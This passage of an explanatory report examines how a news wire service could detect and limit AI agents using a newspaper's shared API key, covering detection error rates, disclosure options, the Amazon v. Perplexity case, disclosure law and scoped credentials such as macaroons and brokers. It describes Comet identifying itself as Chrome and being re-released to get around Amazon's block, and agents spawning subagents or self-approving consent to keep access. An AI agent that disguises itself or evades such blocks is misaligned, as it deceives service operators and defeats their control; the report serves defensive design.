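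Deployed defences did worse than the research classifiers. OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome both got past every defence that Fayolle and colleagues tried, including two CAPTCHAs. Wang and colleagues turned on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots, which fully blocked one of the seven agents, Manus. Manus was in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised it because it had identified itself. Neither result is strong evidence about the paid products a large archive might buy.

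### What an API can measure

Most of this evidence is unavailable when a request arrives through an API. There is no page, so the provider can't run a script in it, measure the screen or watch a pointer move. Xu and Li list web-request data as the only data visible from such a client. The wire service can add a connection fingerprint to the address, headers, timing and queries it already has.

The service needs to know whether a person or a model chose each request made with the wire key. Detecting automation can't distinguish the two cases, because software sends all of these requests.

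Three programs use the newspaper's key: a script that fetches football results every Saturday, an assistant that proposes a search and waits for a reporter to approve it, and Tuesday's unattended agent. The table shows what each might leave in the logs.

| | Football script | Assistant that asks first | Unattended agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-Agent line | Common programming library | Possibly the same | Possibly the same |
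| Time of day | Saturday, after the matches | While the reporter is working | Any time |
| Gaps between requests | Short and even | Long and irregular | Several seconds, or very short in bursts |
| Queries | The same every week | Change with the story | Change with the previous results |
| Who chose the query | A person, in advance | A model, with a person's approval | A model |

A script can be hard to tell from an agent. This script's queries never change, but another reporter's script might page through ten years of council stories and leave logs much like those of Tuesday's downloads. Xu and Li found that two of their four classifiers labelled 46 and 47 of 360 script visits as agents, about 13% each. The classifiers had data on page behaviour, which an API lacks. Scripts and agents built with the same tools had identical connection fingerprints.

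The gaps between requests look more promising. In Xu and Li's data, the median gap was 3.2 seconds for agents, 0.6 for people and 0.4 for scripts. Agents were presumably slower because a model needs time to produce its next step. Xu and Li still consider timing unreliable because it is easy to alter, and an agent may alter it even when nobody is trying to hide the agent. If the agent writes and runs a short script to collect every page of results, a simple loop sends the requests, even though the model chose the task. The request for page 212 of the housing stories could easily have come from such a loop.

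The assistant is hard to classify even when all the facts are known. The model wrote the search terms and the reporter approved them, perhaps after careful thought or perhaps with very little. The wire service would receive the same requests either way. Xu and Li count any interaction in which a model's output helps to select an action, which would put the assistant in the same group as the unattended agent. A provider whose licence requires a human to choose each search might disagree, but it couldn't tell from its logs whether the reporter had done so.

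The pattern of queries is probably the best evidence left. An agent may search for names from the stories it has just received, or try five wordings of the same question in a row. A good researcher may do the same, and the shared key mixes everyone's searches together. All five studies in the earlier table used websites, so the wire service can't use their error rates to estimate how often a rule based on query patterns would be wrong.

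The provider could also set a test. Xu and Li wrote passages of around 820 words, each with a question that requires some understanding of the text. Eight language models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly, while two simple scripts answered 21% and 4% correctly. The models typically took one to six seconds.

Xu and Li designed the test to admit agents and keep scripts out, whereas the wire service wants to detect agents. Passing is decent evidence that a model is present, but the service can't conclude much from a failure, because an agent's user can have it ignore the question. The football script would also fail, and it would stop working if the service required an answer. The assistant and the unattended agent could both pass, so the test wouldn't distinguish them. A program could also use a model to pass once and then send everything else from a script.

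The newspaper may be better placed than the wire service to detect an agent. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) found recognisable patterns in the timing and volume of encrypted traffic between users and agents, and *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.866 for detection based on such patterns. The wire service can't use this method because that traffic never passes through its systems, but the newspaper might be able to if the reporter connects to the agent over the office network. Even then, according to *Detecting Shadow AI*, the method gives only a probability and doesn't show which user was responsible.

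### When half the flags are wrong

Suppose a provider has 10,000 accounts, and agents run 200 of them. The provider's detector catches 95% of the agents and wrongly flags 2% of the other accounts. That would be a very good detector, given how little evidence an API offers.

It correctly flags 0.95 × 200 = 190 accounts and wrongly flags 0.02 × 9,800 = 196. The chance that a flagged account really belongs to an agent is therefore

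190 / (190 + 196) ≈ 49%.

The detector is rarely wrong about any one account, but accounts without agents outnumber those with agents 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces many false flags. Catching the ten missed agents would raise the share of flags that are correct to only 51%, whereas cutting the false-flag rate to 0.5% would raise it to 79%. If agents ran 1,000 of the accounts, 84% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

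A false-flag rate of 2% may be optimistic. If the other 9,800 accounts all ran scripts and the detector made mistakes as often as the worst of Xu and Li's classifiers, it would wrongly flag about 1,280 of them. Even if it caught all 200 agents, only about one in seven flags would be correct.

Frequent checks wrongly flag more accounts. If the provider ran the original detector every day for 30 days and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%, of the accounts without agents at least once. Real errors are not independent, because an unusual script tends to look unusual every day. The true figure would therefore be between 2% and 45%.

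Automatic suspension would be a poor response to a flag like this. It would cut off 196 customers, some perhaps close to a deadline, for something they had not done. Some of the 190 correct suspensions would also cut off people who weren't responsible, such as the eleven other reporters who share the wire key.

A rate limit does much less harm when the detector is wrong. If the wire service capped flagged accounts at, say, 200 stories an hour, Tuesday's downloads would slow down and most reporters would never notice. The service could even apply the cap to every account and do without the detector. But a cap won't stop an agent that reads slowly, even if the licence allows only human readers.

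The provider could also ask flagged customers to re-register. It could tell them that their account's activity looks automated, ask whether an agent uses the key, and offer a separate credential if one does. The 196 wrongly flagged customers would lose a few minutes and might be irritated. Many of the other 190 may have no reason to lie, especially if registering the agent lets them keep using it. If a customer doesn't reply, the provider can lower the cap and telephone them before considering suspension.

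A telephone call is useful because it doesn't repeat the detector's mistakes. A second detector with the same error rates and fully independent errors would leave about 180 correct flags and four false ones. In practice, though, if one detector mistakes a script for an agent, another that reads the same logs probably will too. On a call, the person who wrote the script can explain it.

The replies would also help the provider estimate how often its detector is wrong about its own customers. The provider would need to ask a random sample of the 9,614 unflagged accounts too, because the ten agents the detector missed are among them.

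## Deciding what an agent must disclose

A provider that asks customers to register their agents also has to decide how much to ask. It could ask only whether an agent uses the account, or also for the reporter's name and the subject of the story. The table lists six possible disclosures, roughly from least to most intrusive, with what the planning reporter's agent might send for each.

| Disclosure | What the agent might send | What the wire service could then do |
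|---|---|---|
| That an agent is acting | "agent" | Apply its rules for agents |
| Which product | "ExampleResearch 4.1" | Refuse every copy of that product |
| Which platform answers for it | "Example Labs", with a contact address | Complain to someone who can read the agent's logs |
| Which instance | "agent 7f3a" | Refuse that one agent |
| Which user | "reporter-07" | Contact the reporter |
| What task | "Stories about a housing developer since 2015" | Check whether the downloads fit the task |

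The order is only rough, because the name of a product for blind readers suggests that its user is blind, while a random instance number reveals very little about anyone.

A product name doesn't single out one agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a paper on identity for autonomous agents, defines an identifier as an attribute that differs between any two agents in a given domain. Version tags don't meet this definition because agents from the same release share them. The paper calls such attributes partial identifiers. If the sports reporter's agent and the planning reporter's agent run the same release, a service that refuses that release blocks both.

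Instance numbers can also fail when an agent creates subagents to do parts of a task. Flanagan asks what a service needs to know in that case. If the planning reporter's agent, 7f3a, starts five subagents with their own numbers, the service may refuse 7f3a while the subagents keep downloading.

### How much each purpose requires

To stop Tuesday's downloads, the wire service needs a handle that belongs to one agent, covers its subagents and stays the same if the agent restarts. It doesn't need the reporter's name or the story. The newspaper can keep the list that links the handle, 7f3a, to the planning reporter. The wire service refuses requests from 7f3a and tells the newspaper, and all twelve reporters can keep searching. The service learns nothing about the story beyond what it can guess from the searches it already receives.

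An agent usually has to disclose even less for billing. The key already identifies the newspaper, so the service can charge a different price for agent requests as long as they are labeled. It needs a handle only if it charges per agent.

Flanagan suggests that a service may be able to provide information more efficiently if it knows it is dealing with an agent, and the same label is enough for this. The wire service could, for example, send the housing stories as one file instead of hundreds of pages of results.

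The information a provider needs to check licence compliance depends on the licence. If only people may read the articles, a label identifying the reader as an agent is enough. If the licence forbids external AI tools, as Euromoney's does, the provider needs to know which platform runs the agent and whether the text leaves the newspaper's systems. If the licence allows research but not AI training, the provider needs some statement of the task. The word "research" would be enough, although the provider would have to take it on trust.

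Liability requires the most information, but the provider doesn't need all of it when the request arrives. Flanagan calls liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent, and gives the example of one that books a trip over its user's budget. To decide who should pay, someone must establish which parties were involved, what authority they had and what the agent did. In the newspaper's case, the wire service could keep the handle and the request log, while the newspaper kept the reporter's name and instructions. They would combine these records only in a dispute. This arrangement depends on the newspaper keeping good records. A provider that sells to anonymous consumers may reasonably want more information at the time of the request.

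### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon has been in court with the AI company Perplexity since November 2025 over an agent that did not identify itself. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an Assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon already knew whose account it was, but wanted to know when the Assistant, rather than the user, was operating it.

Kaba's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer, gives Amazon's version of events. In November 2024, an earlier Perplexity feature was placing orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed, and Perplexity agreed to stop. In August 2025, Amazon found the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser operating in its store, with the browser identifying itself as Google Chrome. Perplexity refused to label the agent, so Amazon blocked it. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around the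 block.

In the letter, Amazon demanded that Perplexity label its agent and respect Amazon's decisions about agents in its store, so an honest label could have led directly to a ban. Kaba argued that Comet might not choose the best price or delivery method, and that attackers could trick it into giving away customers' data. In a public statement, Amazon compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

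Perplexity replied that the agent works for the user, and that the user's Amazon password stays on their device. Digital Commerce 360 (2025), a trade publication, quoted Perplexity as saying that companies have "no right to discriminate against users" over their choice of AI.

Amazon and Perplexity disagreed in court about whose permission counts under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, which forbids accessing a computer without authorization. Amazon argued that only it could authorize Perplexity. It relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the appeals court held that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users willingly shared their credentials. The law firm Jones Day describes the case in *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The ACLU supported Perplexity, arguing in its *Brief of Amici Curiae American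 Civil Liberties Union* (2026) that a service acting at a user's request, on information the user may see, "stands in the user's shoes".

A district judge agreed with Amazon on 9 March 2026 and granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept the agent out of customers' accounts until the case ended. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026), the order never took effect because the courts suspended it during the appeal.

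On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the injunction. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court's reasoning depended on how Comet works. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's computer communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers and Perplexity had not, so it didn't have to decide whose permission counted. Amazon's claim under California's anti-hacking law failed for the same reason.

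McCarthy (2026) reports in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the court called the Assistant "a tool, not a person". The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for using agents.

The ruling is narrow. Cooley notes that the outcome might differ for an agent with more autonomy, or one whose developer's servers contact the website directly. If the planning reporter's agent runs on a laptop, it resembles Comet in this respect. If it runs in the cloud and sends the wire key from the platform's servers, the wire service may have a stronger claim against the platform.

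The court also left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service for users. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asked in comments on McCarthy's post where the ruling leaves those users. A wire service that relied on its contract would have a claim against its own customer, the newspaper, which may not have known about the agent.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case went back to the district court. Later that month, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit. If that accusation concerns how Comet communicates with Amazon, it could reopen the question that decided the appeal. Amazon also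 blocked Meta's agent, Muse, from its store. A website can still block an agent it recognises, whether or not it can sue the developer.

### Whether any law requires disclosure

Most AI disclosure laws protect people rather than servers. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply AI systems meant to interact directly with people to make sure those people are told they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. If the planning reporter's agent opened a chat with a librarian at the archive, Article 50 could apply. A search request to the archive's server reaches no person, so the article doesn't require a label on it.

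California's 2018 bot law comes a little closer because its definition of "person" includes companies. As enacted, though, it applies only when someone uses a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to encourage a purchase or sale or influence a vote, so it doesn't cover an agent that downloads old stories.

The EU's 2015 payment services directive requires a company that reads people's bank accounts with their permission to identify itself to the bank in every session. The company must do this whether or not it uses AI, but it doesn't have to identify which copy of its software is connecting. A law can therefore require a customer's representative to identify itself to a service, though this one doesn't cover news archives.

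The Amazon case suggests that US law has no general duty either. Amazon relied on anti-hacking laws and its own conditions of use, which require agents to identify themselves. The publishers' trade body News/Media Alliance (2026) asked the Ninth Circuit to rule that a bot has no authorized access if it doesn't identify itself where a site expressly requires it to, but the court decided the case on other grounds. For now, a wire service that wants agents to identify themselves would do best to write the duty into its contracts. That would bind the newspaper, but not an agent platform that has no contract with the wire service.

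### The case for compulsory disclosure

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) is the best-known proposal for agent identifiers. It would give each instance of an AI system, such as a particular chat session with Claude 3, an ID that anyone dealing with that instance could use to look up information about it. The paper compares these to aircraft IDs, which can identify a particular Boeing 747 and provide information about others of the same class.

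Chan and co-authors look for ways to encourage the use of IDs, which they consider most warranted where an AI system could have a large impact, such as when it makes financial transactions or contacts people. By that standard, the case for requiring an ID is reasonable when Comet buys something but weaker when an agent searches an archive.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares agent IDs to process IDs, which let an operating system monitor or limit one program without disturbing the rest. The wire service can't do this on Tuesday. The paper suggests that services could demand an ID before dealing with an agent, but notes that this is harder for a service that other software also uses, because ordinary programs have no such IDs and giving them all one could be infeasible. The wire service would receive no ID from the football script or from an agent whose user was hiding it, so a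 missing ID would do little to help it tell them apart.

Publishers also have commercial reasons to want disclosure. News/Media Alliance, which represents more than 2,200 US publishers, explained that advertisers pay more when a publisher can show that its readers are human. Affiliate links, which earn a publisher money when a reader buys something, don't work unless a person follows them. These are good reasons for a newspaper's website, but they matter less to a wire service that earns its money from subscriptions. The Alliance's argument that licences lose value when publishers can't enforce access controls applies to both.

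Voluntary disclosure also puts honest agents at a disadvantage, because a website can easily block an agent that identifies itself but may admit one that claims to be Chrome. A legal duty to disclose would reduce what large companies gain by hiding their agents, since regulators can identify and fine them. It would have less effect on an agent running on a reporter's laptop, because a provider has no reliable way to detect an agent that breaks the rule.

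### Objections and possible answers

Flanagan worries most that services could connect a person's activities across different parts of life. An agent's requests may reveal what someone was trying to do as well as which sites they visited. In Flanagan's example, a person asks an agent for a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No single company needs to know all of this, but a company that could combine the agent's requests might work it out.

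This is partly compatible with the providers' reasons. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the software, and Flanagan accepts that software can be identified as an agent without identifying its user. The danger comes from the extra information that companies exchange to establish trust in the agent. In Amazon's case, the label would also have been attached to a logged-in customer's record, so Amazon would have learned which customers use a rival's assistant.

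A newspaper could reduce the risk of tracking by giving each provider a different handle for the same agent. It could compute the handle as

*h* = F(*k*, *a*, *p*)

where *a* is the agent's internal number, *p* is the provider's name and *k* is a secret that only the newspaper holds. F is a keyed hash, a function that turns these inputs into a random-looking string. The wire service would always receive the same handle for the planning reporter's agent, and could refuse it. The archive would receive a different one. Without *k*, the two companies couldn't match the handles. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) makes a similar distinction between local identifiers, which work within one domain, and global identifiers, which work anywhere on the internet.

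Separate handles don't prevent all tracking. If both companies received a search for the same obscure developer from the same network address within a minute, they could probably guess that one agent sent both. Separate handles also have a drawback for providers, because the archive couldn't tell from an agent's handle that the wire service had banned it.

Separate handles would not help journalists who need to go unnoticed. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) describes how ProPublica used software that posed as an ordinary Amazon shopper without a Prime membership, and found that Amazon's algorithm hid the best deals from many customers. If the software had been required to identify itself, even as "agent", Amazon could have shown it different results. The ACLU also warned that a platform under investigation might shut the research down. It cited a survey of 167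 researchers in which more than half of those interviewed feared that X would sue them. The survey also found that researchers had dropped, delayed or changed over 100 studies of the platform.

A licensed archive is a different case because the newspaper signs in under its own name, so the archive already knows who is searching and an agent label would add little. Stating the task, however, could do real harm. If the archive's owner had also invested in the housing developer, the stated task would alert the owner to the story before the reporter had called anyone for comment. A compulsory rule could exempt covert tests of public websites, but somebody would then have to decide who counts as a journalist or researcher.

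Providers could also use disclosure against competitors. EFF points out that Amazon has its own shopping agent, Rufus, which covers only products sold on Amazon, while Comet can compare prices across shops. Leaving out the product name would stop a provider from singling out one rival, but the provider could still ban every agent except its own. To prevent that, the duty to disclose would need to come with a rule against refusing agents merely because they compete.

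For some disabled people, an agent may be the easiest or only way to use a website. Flanagan mentions people who need help navigating websites, and EFF warned that Amazon's position would let websites forbid screen readers. A blind reporter whose agent reads archive pages aloud would lose access if the archive refused all agents. An exemption for disabled users would help, but the reporter might have to reveal the disability to get it. A better policy would be to limit how much any account downloads and allow agents that read at roughly a person's pace.

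Compulsory IDs would also give power to whoever issues them. A registry could charge high fees, favour large platforms or reject an agent that the newspaper's own developer wrote. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* prefers identifiers that agents' operators can generate cryptographically, without a central provider. However, an operator could then generate a new identifier after every ban. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* warns that each vendor may build its own identity system, leaving developers to support them all. The wire service can avoid most of these problems by issuing the handle itself, because it already has a contract with the newspaper and only needs to recognise the agent on its own system.

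## Giving the agent a separate, limited credential

The simplest handle that the wire service could issue is another API key. Suppose it lets the newspaper create several keys under one subscription. For each key, it stores a label and some limits, counts the downloads, and provides a way to revoke that key alone. The newspaper might set up three:

| Label | Used by | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Newsroom | Twelve reporters | Text stories |
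| Football results | The Saturday script | Sports stories, 200 a week |
| Research agent | The planning reporter's agent | Text stories, 500 a day |

With these sub-keys, the agent's downloads on Tuesday stop at 500 stories, and the wire service can see which key reached its limit. If the agent keeps retrying, the service can revoke that key without interrupting the reporters or the football script. Because the script and the agent have separate keys, the service can tell them apart without a detector.

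The service should also cap total downloads for each subscription, or a customer could create ten agent keys and download 5,000 stories a day. It should let people create keys only after signing in to the account. If an agent's key could create other keys, the agent could use those to keep its access after the service revoked the first one.

The service relies on the newspaper to label its keys correctly. If the research agent's key stops at 500 stories and the newsroom key doesn't, an impatient reporter has a good reason to paste the newsroom key into the agent, and the service can then no longer tell the agent's requests from the newsroom's. The service could make this less tempting by giving agent keys a useful feature that the newsroom key lacks, such as search results in a single file. A sub-key is also a bearer credential, so anyone who steals a copy can use it, though an expiry date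 limits how long. NIST notes that many agents run only briefly and that their credentials should be just as short-lived.

A website can also let an agent sign in without sending its key. *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks* (Kim and Kim, 2026) describes a prototype in which one user has three agents. The user asks an authorization service to create a session key for an agent, and the agent then collects it. To sign in, the agent uses the key to compute a code from a random number that the website displays. Someone who intercepts the code doesn't learn the key, though software that can read the agent's memory might. The agent has to sign in again after two hours, one hour or five minutes, depending on how much the user trusts it.

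### Scopes and detailed permissions

OAuth scopes, such as `articles.read`, work well for broad categories but badly for amounts. An archive that wanted to offer daily limits would need a separate scope for each possible limit, such as 500 articles or 501.

Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *RFC 9396*, define an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which replaces the short name with a structured description. Suppose the planning reporter wants an agent to search and read the archive for eight hours, with no bulk export and at most 500 articles a day. The agent's program could ask for this:

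```
[{
  "type": "archive_access",
  "locations": ["https://archive.example/api"],
  "actions": ["search", "read"],
  "datatypes": ["articles"],
  "max_articles_per_day": 500,
  "valid_hours": 8
}]
```

The standard requires only the `type` field, and the archive decides what each type may contain. The standard also offers `locations`, `actions` and `datatypes` as common fields, and the archive defined the last two fields in the permission itself. The permission doesn't allow bulk export because its list of actions doesn't include it.

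A permission covers every listed action on every listed kind of data. If the reporter added photographs to `datatypes`, the agent could both search and read them. To let it search photographs but read only articles, the program would have to send two descriptions.

The authorization server must refuse a request that contains an unknown type or field. If it recognizes them all, it shows the reporter what access the program is requesting, and the reporter might approve access to only 200 articles. The server then issues a token and returns the permission granted, which may differ from the request. It must also provide the details of that permission to the archive's API, either inside the token or when the API queries the server about the token.

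The archive's API has to count the articles, since a number in a token doesn't go down when the agent reads one. If the count restarts with each new token, an agent can get another 500 articles by renewing its token. The archive could instead keep a single count for the reporter's original approval and stop renewals after eight hours. But if that count resets at midnight, an agent that starts at eight in the evening could still read 500 articles before midnight and 500 after. Counting over a rolling 24 hours would prevent this.

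The cap protects the archive more than the ban on bulk export does, because an agent can export a collection by reading one article at a time. At 2,000 articles an hour, an agent would read 16,000 in eight hours without the cap, but the cap would stop it after fifteen minutes.

The consent screen is a weak point. NIST warns that agents which ask for approval too often train their users to click "allow" without reading, which is a reason to ask the reporter once for the day's work rather than once per search. If the agent controls the reporter's signed-in browser, it might also click "allow" itself. The details of the request normally pass through the browser too, and Lodderstedt and colleagues note that the user could alter them there. A program can prevent this by signing the request or sending it directly to the authorization server, but neither method proves that a person clicked "allow".

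To offer this, an archive must define its permission types, design the consent screen and make its API enforce each limit. It also needs its own rules for deciding whether one permission is narrower than another, because the standard has no general method. According to *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), the standard gives programs no way to discover how to fill in a provider's types, so agent developers rely on separate arrangements with each provider. The draft proposes a machine-readable description of those types.

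### Tokens that the holder can narrow

A program with a broad OAuth token can ask the authorization server for a narrower one, but it needs a separate request for each token. If the planning reporter's agent starts five subagents that each need a smaller permission, it must make five more requests. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduces a token that its holder can narrow without contacting the issuer.

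Macaroons use HMAC, a common keyed hash, to compute a short code from a secret key and a message. No one knows a practical way to produce the right code for a new message without the key, or to recover the key from a code.

The archive starts with a root key *K*, which it keeps secret, and an identifier for the new token. It computes

*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)

and gives the planning reporter the identifier and *s*₀. Each restriction *r*ᵢ that anyone adds later produces a new code, with the previous code as the key:

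*s*ᵢ = HMAC(*s*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ)

Suppose the reporter wants to limit an agent to searching and reading until five o'clock. The reporter's software adds two restrictions:

*r*₁ = "action is search or read", so *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, *r*₁)

*r*₂ = "time is before 17:00 on Tuesday", so *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, *r*₂)

It gives the agent the identifier, both restrictions in readable form, and *s*₂. It keeps *s*₀ and discards *s*₁. When the agent sends a request, the archive looks up *K*, recomputes *s*₀, *s*₁ and *s*₂ in turn, and compares this *s*₂ with the code it received. Then it checks that both restrictions hold for the request.

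At six o'clock, the agent might try to drop the time limit. The archive would then require *s*₁, the code for a token with only *r*₁. The agent has only *s*₂, and it can't recover *s*₁ from that because *s*₁ was the key used to compute *s*₂. If the agent dropped *r*₁ and kept the time limit, the archive would require HMAC(*s*₀, *r*₂), which the agent can't compute without *s*₀. The agent also can't change "17:00" to "23:00", because it would need *s*₁ to compute the new code.

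The agent can add restrictions, because *s*₂ is all it needs to compute *s*₃. Without asking anybody, it could limit a subagent to articles about housing. Adding "time is before 23:00" would not extend its access, since every restriction must hold and the earlier deadline still applies.

None of this helps if the agent can read the reporter's original token, because it could use *s*₀ to make itself a token with no restrictions. So the reporter's software has to keep *s*₀ somewhere the agent can't reach, which is harder if both run on the same laptop under the same account.

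A macaroon doesn't show who added its restrictions, and the archive can't tell from a time limit that the token belongs to an agent. The archive could support a special restriction that identifies the agent, such as "record as agent 7f3a". The reporter would have to add it honestly, but neither the agent nor its subagents could remove it.

That restriction would also make the token easier to withdraw. All tokens that descend from *s*₀ share an identifier, so if the archive deletes the root key behind it, the reporter loses access along with the agent. Birgisson and colleagues mention a list of invalid macaroons as one alternative. Because the archive recomputes every code in the chain, it could block the code that follows "record as agent 7f3a" and so refuse that agent and any subagent whose token derives from the agent's. Checking the reporter's own token never produces that code, so the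 reporter would keep access.

A restriction can also require fresh proof from another party. The newspaper could give the agent a token that works only with a recent confirmation from the newspaper's sign-on system. The newspaper could then stop the agent by no longer issuing confirmations, without contacting the archive. The archive can check a confirmation without a direct arrangement with the sign-on system, because the token carries an encrypted key for checking it.

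*Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) formally analyses the design and, according to Birgisson and colleagues, provides security proofs for three versions. The cryptography is also fast. On their test server, one HMAC took 2.8 microseconds, while an RSA signature, a common public-key type, took 458 microseconds to make and 27 to verify.

Adoption is the harder part. Madden (2024) shows how OAuth access tokens can work as macaroons, with scope and expiry time as restrictions. If a token has more than one expiry time, the earliest applies. But Madden also lists the lack of a standard as a reason not to use macaroons. The archive and the agent's developer would have to agree on how to write "action is search or read", and the wire service might choose a different wording.

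### Biscuit and the Agent Identity Protocol

Only someone with the root key can check an ordinary macaroon, and anyone with that key can also make a macaroon with any permissions they like. This is fine when the archive checks its own tokens, but riskier if a separate company hosts the archive's photographs, because that company would need the key too.

Public-key signatures avoid this problem. In a version outlined by Birgisson and colleagues, each holder receives a private key along with the token. To pass on narrower access, the holder signs the new restrictions with that key, creates a new key pair for the next holder, and hands over only the new private key. The next holder can't remove the restrictions, because doing so would require the earlier private key. The photograph host could check the whole chain with the archive's public key but couldn't issue tokens.

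Biscuit, a token format that the hosting company Clever Cloud helped create, has these properties. Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) describes macaroon restrictions as awkward because each service must design its own way to write and test them. Biscuit instead provides a Datalog-based language in which developers write facts and rules, and a program checks whether a request satisfies them.

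At least one live service lets customers narrow their own Biscuit tokens. Clever Cloud's *Token Attenuation* explains how a customer of its messaging service can use a command-line tool to limit a token to topics whose names start with a chosen prefix. The Eclipse Foundation now hosts Biscuit and lists version 6.0.0 as released in June 2025. A provider could therefore start from maintained software, but would still need to define facts such as "this request is a bulk export".

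*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) presents the Agent Identity Protocol, which builds on Biscuit. A single delegation from user to agent uses a signed JWT. Longer chains use a Biscuit token, to which each delegation adds a signed block. Each block records who delegated the authority, who received it and the purpose, and it narrows the permissions. The first block sets the maximum length of the chain.

A macaroon starts with the provider, but the newspaper's own system would sign the first block of an AIP token. The archive would fetch the newspaper's public key from the newspaper's website, and would also need its own record of what the newspaper subscribes to. The newspaper could then use one system to issue tokens for several providers, as long as they all accepted AIP.

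Prakash's tests suggest that speed wouldn't be an obstacle. Verifying a JWT took 0.049 milliseconds in one programming language and 0.189 in another. Each delegation added roughly 340 to 380 bytes to a Biscuit token, so a token with five delegations still fit within 2.5 kilobytes. In ten runs with two calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, AIP took 2.35 of about 2,750 milliseconds, or less than 0.1%. The tests ran on one computer, so they don't show how AIP would perform under a provider's normal load.

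The security results are less informative than they look. Prakash describes one scenario for each of six kinds of attack and repeats it 100 times, which is closer to six tests than 600. AIP rejected every attack, including expired tokens, altered tokens and attempts to use a tool that nobody had granted. Ordinary signed JWTs stopped four of the six kinds. The two they missed were a chain that was too long and a delegation with a blank purpose. Both break rules that AIP introduced, and any text in the purpose field satisfies the second rule.

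AIP sets a budget ceiling on each token but keeps no running total of spending. Suppose the archive charges for each article and the newspaper gives the planning reporter's agent a $5 budget. The agent could start five subagents and pass the full $5 to each. Every token would stay within its parent's limit, but together the subagents could spend $25 unless some other system added up the bills, which Prakash leaves to the software that runs the agents. The reference software also has no revocation checks and relies on tokens that expire within an hour.

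Someone still has to choose the limits. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes systems in which software picks an agent's permissions by matching them to the meaning of the task. One of these systems then issues macaroons, which use cryptography to prevent anyone from widening those permissions later. But if the software wrongly included bulk export at the start, every agent in the chain could still receive that permission.

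### When the provider offers only one key

Sub-keys and narrowable tokens work only if the provider supports them. If the wire service offers only one key, the newspaper can run a credential broker, a program that holds the key and makes requests on behalf of others.

The newspaper would first ask the wire service for a new key, because the old one is in the agent's settings and probably in several reporters' notes. It would store the new key only in the broker. The broker would issue separate passes to the reporters, the football script and the research agent. To search for stories, the agent would send the broker a request with its pass. The broker would check the pass, replace it with the wire service's key, forward the request and return the stories.

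On Tuesday, the newspaper could cancel the agent's pass without affecting anyone else's. It could also have set a limit of 500 stories a day, which the broker can enforce because every request goes through it. The wire service would notice only that its busiest customer was making fewer requests. It still sees one key, so if it can't reach the newspaper, it can only slow down or cut off the whole newsroom.

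Hartman (2026), in *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, calls this arrangement a proxy gateway and compares it with two others. In the one Hartman prefers, the broker uses the real credential to obtain a short-lived token, which the agent presents directly to the provider. This is faster than the gateway, but the provider has to support such tokens. In the other, which Hartman discourages, the broker gives the agent the real key and revokes it when the task ends. At the newspaper, revoking the key would disconnect twelve reporters every time an agent finished its work. Of the three, only the gateway suits a provider with a single key. Hartman's proposal is an individual draft with no formal standing at the IETF, and was due to expire on 30 September 2026.

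Several teams have built something similar. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare system in which a small program running alongside each agent holds its keys. An audit had found credentials scattered through configuration files, some of which any user of the machine could read. The program also limits how often the agent sends requests, how large they are and where they go. An attacker who takes over the agent can still send requests through the program, but can't steal the keys.

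A stricter broker offers only particular actions. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) presents a prototype that checks each web request against a fixed format before adding the secret. The newspaper could use this approach to let the agent search stories but not change the account's alerts. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (Sweeney, 2026) proposes using existing standards to hide OAuth tokens from agents.

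The evidence that brokers keep keys secret is encouraging but limited. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports that an agent using a product called Corvic Security Vault completed an authenticated request without holding a reusable credential, and that the vault sent no credentials to unrelated sites. The authors ran both experiments in their own account, with services they had set up for them. They list least privilege and the approval of individual actions among the remaining problems, since an agent can still overuse a key it can't see.

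agentgateway (2026), a project that makes software for routing agents' requests, calls the pattern "much easier to describe than to build". An agent must be unable to go around the broker, so Hartman recommends blocking direct connections from the agent to the provider. The newspaper can do this on its own network but may not be able to on a laptop at a reporter's kitchen table. Keeping the new wire key out of reporters' hands solves most of that problem. It doesn't help with the archive, where the planning reporter has a password and could let an agent use the signed-in browser.

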